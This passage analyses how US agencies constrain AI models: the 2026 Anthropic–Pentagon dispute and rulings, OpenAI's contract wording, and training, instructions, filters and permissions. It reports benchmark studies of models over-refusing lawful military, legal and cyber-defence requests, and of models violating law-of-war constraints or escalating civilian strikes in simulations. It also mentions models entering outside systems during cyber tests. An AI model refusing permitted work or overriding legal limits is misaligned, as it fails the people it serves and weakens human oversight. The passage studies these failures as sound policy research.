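Tillipman rejects both positions. She argues that rules on surveillance and lethal force need public debate and accountability, and should outlast any single deal, which the parties can rewrite in a weekend. She concludes that Congress should write the rules and courts should interpret them. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, made a similar point about his employer's agreement. According to TechRadar, he thought people's safety shouldn't depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies".

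This view avoids two of the earlier objections, because legislators are elected and a judge is independent of the agency that wants to use the model. Its weakness is that legislatures and courts can be slow. OpenAI and the Pentagon announced new wording on surveillance three days after their first agreement, but the Senate committee that drafted a statutory rule on human judgement in June 2026 was still waiting for a final defence act in December. Courts can't act until somebody brings a case, and the target of a secret programme has no reason to bring one.

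Acting quickly also has drawbacks. Altman admitted that OpenAI's first deal was "rushed", and the parties had to amend it almost at once. Congress might also write a worse rule than either company proposed, or expressly permit what the companies want to forbid. Tillipman's argument is about who has the authority to decide, so it would still apply if Congress decided badly.

The three positions differ most over what should happen while no law covers a particular use. The administration would let officials go ahead, and Anthropic would let them do so only with another supplier's product. Tillipman wants Congress to legislate, but that doesn't settle what contracting officers should agree to in the meantime.

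A temporary contract term could fill the gap. The invented coast guard and its supplier could agree to leave out phone tracking for two years or until the legislature rules on it, whichever comes first. The coast guard would miss some boats it could otherwise have found, but it could start tracking phones if legislators approved. If it tracked phones first and legislators later objected, officials would already have read months of records, and that couldn't be undone. Waiting therefore seems the better default for surveillance at home. The case for waiting is less clear for weapons, because an enemy may not wait.

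### Anthropic and the Pentagon, from 2024 to March 2026

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon's use was looser than its commercial policy, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work with those limits in force, after 18 months of vetting.

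In the autumn of 2025, as the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Hegseth's strategy memo of January 9, 2026 made "any lawful use" a general requirement for the department's AI contracts. On January 15, Amodei wrote to Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations.

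Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By the company's account, which the government didn't dispute in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. A supply chain risk designation lets the government exclude a company from sensitive procurement because someone might sabotage or tamper with its products. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

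The Pentagon sent new contract language shortly before the deadline. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". On February 26 Amodei publicly refused the demand. He accepted that the department could choose another contractor and offered to help with the changeover.

President Trump announced the government's response on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey "their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply chain risk designation. He also banned every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later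 conceded that no statute authorized this ban.

Michael set out the reasons for the designation afterwards, in a four-page memo he finished on March 2, the next working day. He cited Anthropic's terms of service, the "approval role" it had allegedly sought, its statements to the press, and a question one of its executives had asked about the use of Claude in an operation. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

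### The wording of OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set out the company's limits and some of the contract's clauses on February 28, a day after the deal. OpenAI's three "red lines" ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The company argued that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's, partly because it would run its own technical safeguards. It also told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

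The published clauses are narrower than the red lines. They let the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes", with exceptions. One bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". But Directive 3000.09 lets the Pentagon field weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, usually after a senior review. For a weapon that has passed that review, it is hard to name a policy that "requires human control", so the exception may not apply.

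The first version of the surveillance clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", but a supervisor's approval might count as a constraint, and records on open sale might not count as private. On March 2 OpenAI published two additional sentences that close much of these gaps. The first bars the Pentagon, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including by buying or using personal data sold commercially. The amendment, as published, leaves the weapons clause unchanged.

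The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" can be read in two ways. On one reading, the parties agreed to a ban on domestic surveillance and noted that it fits with existing law. On the other, the ban covers only surveillance that those laws already forbid, so it would add no limit beyond "all lawful purposes". The difference matters for location records, which an agency can legally buy without a warrant. Only the first reading bars the Pentagon from using OpenAI's model to track Americans with purchased records.

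Tillipman favours the narrower reading, because the clause refers to laws that the Pentagon itself interprets and applies. But she doesn't discuss the second sentence, which counts against her view. If the ban covered only illegal surveillance, there would have been little reason to mention commercial data, much of which is legal to buy. The broader reading therefore seems better, at least for purchased records. However, the Pentagon would be the first to decide which reading to follow, and OpenAI might never learn of its decision.

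Tillipman's other criticism, of the word "intentionally", is harder to answer. The word makes the ban depend on the user's purpose, and the second sentence has the same weakness because it refers to "deliberate" tracking. Suppose the invented coast guard had signed a contract with this wording and bought phone records to find boats. Fishermen take their phones home at night, so after a month the system would also hold a record of where every fisherman sleeps. The coast guard could truthfully say that it was looking for smugglers and had not set out to monitor fishermen.

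A rule about results would be easier to check. The contract could require the system to delete a phone's records within an hour of the phone coming ashore, and an auditor could count any records left after that. An agency that broke the rule by accident would still have to fix the fault.

In its own list of questions and answers, OpenAI says that later changes to the law or government policy would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". That phrase does not appear in the clauses OpenAI published. Those clauses mention "applicable law" and "Department policy" with no date, which would ordinarily mean whatever is in force when the Pentagon uses the system.

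The exception is Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites by its date, January 25, 2023. But that date appears in a sentence about testing, and the ban on directing autonomous weapons is in a separate, undated sentence. This could soon matter, because the White House has ordered an update of the directive. If the new version relaxes the rules on human control, OpenAI could argue that the old one still governs its model, and the Pentagon could reply that the ban is undated. An unpublished part of the agreement may settle the question. If it doesn't, one sentence fixing the versions of all the rules would have settled it.

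OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. The two new sentences don't include that promise. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on March 3 that the parties had agreed on the changes but had not yet signed them.

Anthropic wanted contract terms that prohibited two named uses. OpenAI accepted terms that mostly refer to laws and policies outside the contract. The supplier would have a say in a dispute under Anthropic's terms, because the dispute would be about what the contract means. Disputes under OpenAI's terms would usually be about what the law means, which the government's own lawyers interpret first.

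### The August 2026 ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The case in California concerned a procurement law for national security systems, along with Trump's and Hegseth's public orders. Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27.

Her central finding was that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The company had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government could win by proving that it would have taken the same measures without that speech.

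Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. Lin rejected this. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years while praising Claude, and nobody there had mentioned a supply chain risk until the argument became public. The punishment came a day after Amodei's statement, and Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric" in his announcement.

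Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to notice and a chance to respond, and that the Pentagon had misused the procurement law. That law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system. She read it as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had disagreed openly about contract terms. The law also requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and nothing in the record showed that Hegseth had considered any.

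The ruling protects a supplier that argues publicly for its limits, but it doesn't oblige the government to accept them. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendors, and her decision allows it to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. She did not need to decide whether "any lawful use" is a proper contract term, or which uses a contract must exclude. If the Pentagon had quietly let Anthropic's contract expire and bought from another supplier, Anthropic would have had a much weaker case.

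Supporters of the government thought that Lin had underestimated the military's problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Both Thayer and Amodei accept that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The remaining question is whether the government may do more than buy from another supplier.

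### The Washington appeals case

Anthropic's other lawsuit challenged a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

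On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "had ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk. The majority also held that Hegseth had acted within the Constitution, and treated balancing the risks of a new technology as part of his job.

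The two rulings concern separate designations, so both can stand. Under them, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but it may not bar its contractors from all business with Anthropic, and civilian agencies may not carry out Trump's order. But the judges disagree about much the same events. Lin found no articulable reason to suspect sabotage, while the majority in Washington found enough evidence of risk to justify exclusion.

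For other suppliers, the appeals ruling may matter more than the Californian one. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the appeals ruling for widening what can count as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. A company that wants to keep a limit in its contract must now consider that the Pentagon could exclude it for doing so, and a small firm with one large government customer would probably drop the limit.

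Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The court had not announced a decision by late November. According to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), it will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The government has also appealed Lin's March order to another appeals court, which paused that case at both sides' request until the Washington court ruled.

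### A draft clause for civil contracts

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, has proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies. The draft, as Tillipman described it in March 2026, would require AI suppliers to allow the government to use their systems for any lawful purpose, and would stop those systems from refusing work because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". It is unclear whether GSA has since adopted the rule.

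If the invented coast guard were an American civilian agency, the clause would settle its disagreement about phone records by overriding the supplier's ban on tracking people. The coast guard could go ahead as soon as its lawyers approved. An integrator that had built the coast guard's system on a commercial model would need the same permission from the model's supplier, because otherwise it would be promising the government something it had no right to offer.

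The government's case is weaker here than in defence. If a supplier forbids a benefits office one use of its model, no military operation is at risk, and the office normally has time to find another model. The people affected are also mostly the country's own residents, so gaps in privacy law matter more.

The best argument for an "any lawful use" clause is that a supplier's general rules can get in the way of ordinary public work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. A company that sells to everyone has reason to be cautious about questions on dangerous diseases, but a public health agency has to ask them. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to adapt the model to the agency's mission. They did this without the clause, although an agency with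 less influence over its supplier might have waited longer.

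## Constraints built into the system

A directive or a contract term works only if people follow it. Engineers can also build a limit into the system, so that a forbidden action fails even if the user wants it to succeed.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Between 2007 and 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a built-in constraint for armed robots, with funding from the US Army. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that kept steam engines running within safe bounds. It sat between the software that proposed an action and the hardware that would carry it out.

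The governor turned data from sensors and maps into simple statements, for example that the target was inside the permitted zone or close to a hospital. It then ran three checks on any lethal action:

1. Prohibitions: if any active prohibition applied, such as the ban on attacking cultural property, the governor blocked the action.
2. Obligations: at least one rule had to call for the attack, such as a mission order to engage enemy convoys. If none did, the robot held its fire.
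3. Proportionality: starting with the most effective weapon, the governor looked for the release point that would do the least collateral damage. If the damage was still too high for the importance of the target, it tried a weaker weapon, and if no weapon passed, it blocked the attack.

In one simulation, an uncrewed aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the permitted zone. The governor blocked the strike because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another simulation, a convoy was close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, and allowed the strike although it might kill the people in the taxi. The weapon data and damage limits were hypothetical.

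The design let an operator override the governor. The technology writer Paul Hyman reported that a message would then go to military lawyers for review, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. Arkin said he didn't know whether the Pentagon intended to use the design.

All three checks relied on the statements about the target without verifying them. Arkin's team said it was a major assumption that a robot could identify targets accurately in the confusion of war and estimate how certain it was. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey objected in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that a computer needs every element of a procedure spelled out, and that nobody has a definition of a civilian precise enough to program.

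Sharkey's objection only partly applies to today's models, because they learn from examples and can use a word like "civilian" without a formal definition. But they can't make up for false information. A governor relying on the outdated record of the building in Minab would not have protected it as a school.

### One rule in four places

Suppose the invented coast guard decides that its system must not track people by their phones. It could put that rule in any of four places:

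- Training: the supplier trains the model to decline requests to follow someone's phone.
- Instructions: the integrator adds the rule to the standing text that the model receives with every request.
- Filters: a separate program checks requests and answers, and stops any that look like phone tracking.
- Permissions: an administrator gives the system no access to phone records.

Arkin's governor was a filter, although it checked actions rather than text. A system should usually use all four at once, because they fail in different ways.

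### Training

The supplier controls training, and the commissioning body usually can't inspect or edit the result. What a model learns in training stays with it wherever it runs, including on a classified network that the supplier can't see. Training also suits rules that are hard to write as a formula. But it only makes a model more likely to follow a rule, without guaranteeing that it will, and only testing can show how strong the tendency is.

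Models answer questions about the law of war fairly well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American texts about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. In one question, an attack would probably kill 15 civilians, and the model had to pick the rule that applied, which is that the attack may go ahead only if the expected harm isn't excessive compared with the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions. Average accuracy ranged from 81 to 95 per cent. Questions on moral reasoning and the treatment of prisoners were harder, even for the better models.

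Applying the law inside a plan is more difficult. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and asked nine models to recommend a course of action. These are the results for six of them, from January and February 2026:

| Model | Legal constraints respected when it answered | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
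| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (small) | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (small) | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Even the best model violated about one constraint in twelve. The small models, which can run on a laptop in the field, sometimes approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals have legal protection. Models that named the relevant constraint usually complied with it, so most violations seem to come from failing to identify a legal problem.

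Models that refuse more often do not always comply better with the law. Among the leading models, GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude and still complied less. Li and colleagues conclude that refusals have nothing to do with compliance, but that goes too far, since the small models refused least and also broke the law most. The refusals also depended more on politics than on law. The three leading commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region, where the violence was similar.

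The ranking calls for some caution because the three AI models that scored the answers were also among the nine models tested, and they came first, second and fourth. They scored the answers using checklists from experts in military law.

In the same experiment, Li and colleagues compressed Qwen3.5-4B by cutting the precision of its stored numbers from 16 bits to 4, as engineers often do to fit a model onto a small device. Its score for tactical quality fell by about a fifth, but its legal compliance dropped from 38.5 to 14.5 per cent. Officials who test only the full model before deploying the compressed one could easily miss this loss of compliance.

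Models can also choose more harmful strikes as a conflict goes on. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which one model played six countries over 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions. The expected civilian harm per strike on civilian or dual-use targets rose from 16.5 deaths in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. At least one strike on a civilian target occurred in 16.7 per cent of the runs with Gemini 2.5, about a third with GPT-4o and 66.7 per cent with Llama 3.1. These were older models, and they rarely chose to strike civilian targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per run, out of up to 252 actions.

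Models from several leading companies entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, which is further evidence that training alone doesn't secure compliance.

Suppliers publish some of their aims for training. In January 2026 Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training, which explains how the model should behave and why. It covers the company's general-access models, so a commissioning body can't assume that a specialised government model follows it.

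Much less is public about models made for governments. When Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in 2025, it said they refuse less often when they work with classified material. OpenAI says it isn't providing the Pentagon with models that lack safety training. Neither company seems to have published a full account of how its government models differ from its ordinary ones.

### Refusals of lawful work

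Training can also make a model too cautious. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2 per cent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Claude 4.5 Opus refused 45.1 per cent and GPT-5.2 refused 95.2 per cent.

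Those rates don't show how often soldiers would meet refusals in ordinary use, because the veterans had to write realistic questions that a model might treat as unsafe. The public models also could not detect that a soldier was asking, and a refusal may be right on a public website even if it would be wrong on a military network. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models.

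Adapting a model for military work doesn't necessarily stop it from refusing questions. EdgeRunner's military version of one of OpenAI's open models refused 96.7 per cent of the questions, against 97.0 per cent for the original.

Johns and colleagues, by contrast, found few refusals in their multiple-choice test. They had checked the questions by hand to exclude violence, and a model only had to pick a letter, but some models still refused questions containing phrases such as "hostile intent". DeepSeek R1, the public model that answered the veterans' questions most often, refused questions in nine of the multiple-choice test's twelve categories. A refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the questions, so a commissioning body needs a set drawn from its own mission. The coast guard's set would include lawful questions about how smugglers hide drugs.

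### Instructions

The integrator or the commissioning body usually writes the standing instructions, and can change them in minutes without the supplier's help. These instructions are a good place for facts about the mission, such as who the users are and which tasks they may give the model. However, they depend on the model's interpretation, and it may misinterpret an instruction, fail to follow it, or stop following it when a user argues.

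An instruction can have the opposite of its intended effect. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models of the kind a court might run on its own computers to keep case files private. The models had to extract the key information from 1,652 paragraphs of facts from Swiss criminal judgments. Llama 3.1 refused 18.8 per cent of the English texts, but 69.0 per cent when the request began by stating that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court.

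The effect varied between models and languages. The same statement raised Llama's refusal rate in German only from 25.6 to 28.5 per cent, but raised the rate for Apertus, a Swiss model, from 1.1 to 19.3 per cent in French. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost nothing with or without the statement.

Cyber defenders have met the same problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports that models refused 43.8 per cent of legitimate requests for help hardening a system against attack, and refused more often when users said they were authorised. The models may have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because people who try to trick them often claim authority. That would be reasonable, since anyone could type such a claim and a model can't check it. But an integrator that tells the coast guard's model it is working for a law enforcement agency should test the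 model with and without that sentence.

### Filters and OpenAI's safeguards

Whoever runs the servers controls the filters. These often rely on classifiers, smaller models trained to recognise one kind of content. A filter works even if the main model would answer the request, and engineers can update it without retraining the main model. However, it can miss a forbidden request in unusual wording, or block a harmless one because of a single word.

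Filters are also easier to remove than trained behaviour, as FitzGerald and colleagues point out. In their test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave blank answers to 12.8 per cent of the questions. They attributed these blanks to filters and counted them separately, because a military customer could probably have the filters removed.

OpenAI relies on control of the servers in its agreement with the Pentagon. By its own account it keeps these safeguards:

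- The Pentagon can use the models only through the cloud, and OpenAI doesn't install them on devices in the field.
- OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers that it can update, and has "full discretion" over it.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers are involved too.

Under this arrangement OpenAI could notice and stop a forbidden use while it was happening, which Anthropic couldn't do once Claude was running on the Pentagon's own systems. OpenAI says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. No outsider has publicly confirmed this, and OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement how much of the classified traffic its staff or classifiers can see.

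The company also argues that a cloud model can't power fully autonomous weapons, because those would need a model on the device. The argument is convincing for a drone that has to work without a radio link. A weapon with a reliable link could in principle use a model in a distant data centre, so for such weapons the protection depends on the classifiers and the staff.

### When a safeguard blocks a lawful request

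OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows the department to use the system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it controls the safeguards. Tillipman asks whether the contract's permission or OpenAI's control would prevail if the company's classifier blocked an analyst's lawful request. Public information does not settle the question.

Both sides could cite the published clause, which permits lawful uses "consistent with" both "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". OpenAI could call its classifier a safety protocol, while the Pentagon could reply that a new company filter is not well established and that operational requirements take priority.

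Hegseth's January 2026 memo demands models free of usage-policy limits. Tillipman thinks this indicates the Pentagon's position on built-in constraints, since the demand can reasonably be read to cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Altman told OpenAI's staff he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests the safeguards will last only as long as the government tolerates them.

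*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, September 2026) described a version of OpenAI's agreement that raised the same issue. The news site had obtained the document through a freedom of information lawsuit. It required OpenAI to deliver, among other things, tested and refined "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". It didn't specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

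An OpenAI spokesperson said that the Pentagon had proposed this wording in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that it was not in the signed contract. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in any active contract with the company.

The government's lawyer in the lawsuit was less consistent, first confirming that the document was the signed version, then withdrawing the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Some days later, the lawyer said it was not the final version and promised the correct one, but gave no date for providing it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was labeled a draft. A separate document shows that OpenAI agreed to some text under the same version number on February 6. A later version, signed on February 27, has the same heading, but the government blacked out everything beneath it.

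These facts fit OpenAI's account if officials released an early draft that the parties later changed and signed. They also fit the lawyer's first answer. The Intercept, which published the report, has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024. The signed text would settle the matter, but the government does not appear to have released it.

The meaning of the phrase is also in dispute. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, thought it probably meant "little or no safeguards". But a customer might also ask for this because its staff keep getting refusals on routine military questions. "Minimal" covers only what the model must answer. A better clause would list both the lawful requests that the model must answer and the requests that it must still refuse.

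### Rules that no single request breaks

Some rules are hard to enforce automatically because the violation isn't visible in any single request. Mass surveillance is the clearest case. Suppose the invented coast guard has bought phone records after all, and an analyst asks where the owner of a certain boat spent last night. That is a normal question about a smuggling suspect. But if 20 analysts each ask it about 100 different boats a day, they cover all 4,000 fishing boats in two days, and the coast guard is watching a whole community through questions that each looked like police work.

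A filter that checks one question at a time would pass them all. The coast guard could instead count how many different people its staff look up, and require a supervisor's approval above 300 a month. That would help, but a large smuggling case might legitimately exceed 300, and analysts could export the records and combine them in a spreadsheet. If the supplier did the counting, it would need a long record of whom the agency was investigating, which an intelligence service has good reason to keep to itself.

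Rules about purpose have a similar problem. The analyst would ask the same question about the boat owner whether she suspected him of smuggling or was his former wife. With weapons, what matters may happen after the model has finished. A request for a set of coordinates doesn't show whether an officer will check them or another program will pass them straight to a missile.

### Permissions

Permissions can handle some of these cases because they don't depend on what the model understands. The commissioning body and its integrator decide which data the system can read, which tools it can use and whether it can send commands. The coast guard could let its model read ship positions and registrations but write only to the watch officer's screen. A patrol order would then require the officer's own login, however the model behaved.

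In Drinkall's simulations, the list of actions included strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. Removing the civilian targets from the list would have cut the rate of such strikes to zero without retraining. But real targets may arrive as coordinates, without a label. A weapon system could reject the coordinates of protected sites, but someone would have to keep the list of sites correct, which brings back the assumption in Arkin's design.

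Permissions often fail because they are too broad. An administrator in a hurry may give the system access to a whole database when it needs only one column. Access granted for one purpose can also serve another. For example, the coast guard needs the register of boat owners to check who runs a boat, but the register also shows where every fisherman lives.

The commissioning body can also change its own permissions. These permissions protect well against a model's mistakes and an operator's curiosity, but they wouldn't stop the head of operations from deciding next year to connect the phone records. A supplier could still prevent this through the model's training or a filter on its own servers, which is a large part of why the Pentagon and its suppliers argue about such controls. A government that doesn't want companies to have that role could give it to a public body instead, for example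 by requiring an inspector outside the coast guard to approve every new data source before an administrator can connect it.

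## Keeping the rules current as the system changes

An official approves a particular version of a system under the rules in force that day. Either the system or the rules can later change while the other stays the same.

Maven is an example of the first problem. By September 10, 2026, the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models and had switched all of Maven Smart System "months ago", Emil Michael told reporters, according to Vincent. The five ethical principles stayed the same while the models changed. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok, xAI's model, far faster than either. He didn't compare error rates, but if the models differ that much in ways users notice, they probably also differ in the mistakes they make, and tests of Claude can't show how often Grok misreads an intelligence report.

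Canada is an example of the second. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes how officials extended the directive to internal services such as hiring and the security screening of staff. A department that already used software to rank job applicants could come under the directive without changing the software. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gave existing systems extra time to meet five of the requirements, including bias testing and peer review. Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, reports that officials have also revised the questionnaire that sets a system's risk level, along with its scoring. The same answers could therefore put a system on a different level a few years later.

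Engineers who read a supplier's release notes are likely to notice changes to the system, while lawyers who read new statutes are likely to notice changes to the law. Few people read both, so a commissioning body needs someone responsible for each.

### Changes that can outdate an approval

On the invented coast guard system, any of these changes could make the original approval unreliable:

| What changes | Invented example | Why the old approval may not hold |
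|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces its model | Scores shift, and the cap on wrongful flags may no longer hold |
| Data | A new radar covers only the northern ports | Northern crews face more searches because the system sees more of their boats |
| Tools | The model can now send messages to patrol boats | Testers checked a system that could only write to a screen |
| Mission | Officers use the scores to find boats in distress | A missed boat may now mean a drowned crew |
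| Users | Part-time harbour staff start reading the proposals | The review rules assumed trained watch officers |
| Law | Small boats must now carry transponders | The system may now flag a boat solely for a missing signal |

The change in the last row is easy to miss because nobody edits the rule or the software. The coast guard barred the system from flagging a boat solely for a missing signal, but only where the law doesn't require a transponder. Once the law requires one, that protection no longer applies.

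New tools have already changed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI platform. Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports that staff built more than 100,000 agents on the platform within five months of its launch, many with a no-code tool. The Pentagon's chief data officer, Gavin Kliger, described a move from a chat window to a platform that "can run tasks on its own". Reviewing each agent for ten minutes would take one person about eight years of full-time work, so in practice officials have to approve the platform as a whole and limit what any agent on it can access.

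### Re-review triggers in existing rules

A re-review trigger is a change that obliges someone to assess the system again. For autonomous weapons, the triggers are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive on human judgement. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if it differs substantially in any of five ways:

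- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments where the military intends to use it
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures that the military expects from an enemy

A weapon approved for finding radar trucks in open desert would probably need a new review before the military used it in a city, even if the software hadn't changed. The fifth trigger covers changes that neither the supplier nor the commissioning body controls. If smugglers learned to broadcast false positions, the invented coast guard's system would become less reliable even if nobody on the government's side had changed anything.

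The difference must be large enough to take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval, and the directive gives no figure for how large that is. The service that owns the weapon first judges whether a review is necessary, and a working group advises on this only if the service asks. The triggers also help only if weapons go through the first review. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. That was under the directive's earlier version, and it may no longer be true.

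The directive also has a lighter duty that covers semi-autonomous weapons. After the first operational tests, any change needs appropriate testing to confirm that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. These tests should be automated wherever feasible, and a change to how the weapon moves between its operating states may require tests of the whole system. Neither duty clearly covers software that only recommends targets, so replacing the model in such a program might not trigger any requirement under the directive.

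Canada's trigger is broader. The responsible official must review and update the Algorithmic Impact Assessment on a schedule, and also whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples of significant modifications:

- better analytical capabilities
- a different group of people affected
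- use for a related service
- use for a different service, including by another department

Routine maintenance, security patches and moving an unchanged system to another host don't count. Retraining a model doesn't count either if it doesn't significantly affect how the system works. But an official can't know whether it did without testing the new version, so the exemption makes sense only if someone runs at least a short test after every retraining.

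### Change plans approved in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has a method that commissioning bodies could borrow. Software that reads medical scans may improve with new data, and a fresh application for every improvement would be slow. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority in December 2022 to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The FDA's guidance for AI devices asks for three things in such a plan:

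1. a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
2. the method for developing and testing each change, including the results that count as a pass
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of those changes

The manufacturer can then make a planned change without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed method. It may need a new application for a significant change outside the plan.

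The hypothetical coast guard could approve monthly retraining on the latest boarding records this way. A retrained version could enter service if it stayed within both thresholds for wrongful flags and caught at least as many offenders in the tests as the version it replaced. Otherwise, the old version would stay in service. A new data source, tool or mission would fall outside the plan and need a new approval.

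This works less well when the supplier makes the changes. A device manufacturer knows what it plans to alter, but the coast guard may learn only that a new general model is available. The coast guard's plan would then have to rely mainly on test results instead of a description of the change. The FDA is also independent of the companies it regulates. If the head of operations both wrote and approved the plan, a low pass mark could turn it into a standing permission to change anything.

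### The 30-day order

In his January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth wrote that the Department of War "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told the department's AI office to arrange a delivery schedule with suppliers that would let it deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The memo makes this "a primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that can't keep up may lose the sale. It doesn't specify which tests a model must pass in those 30 days.

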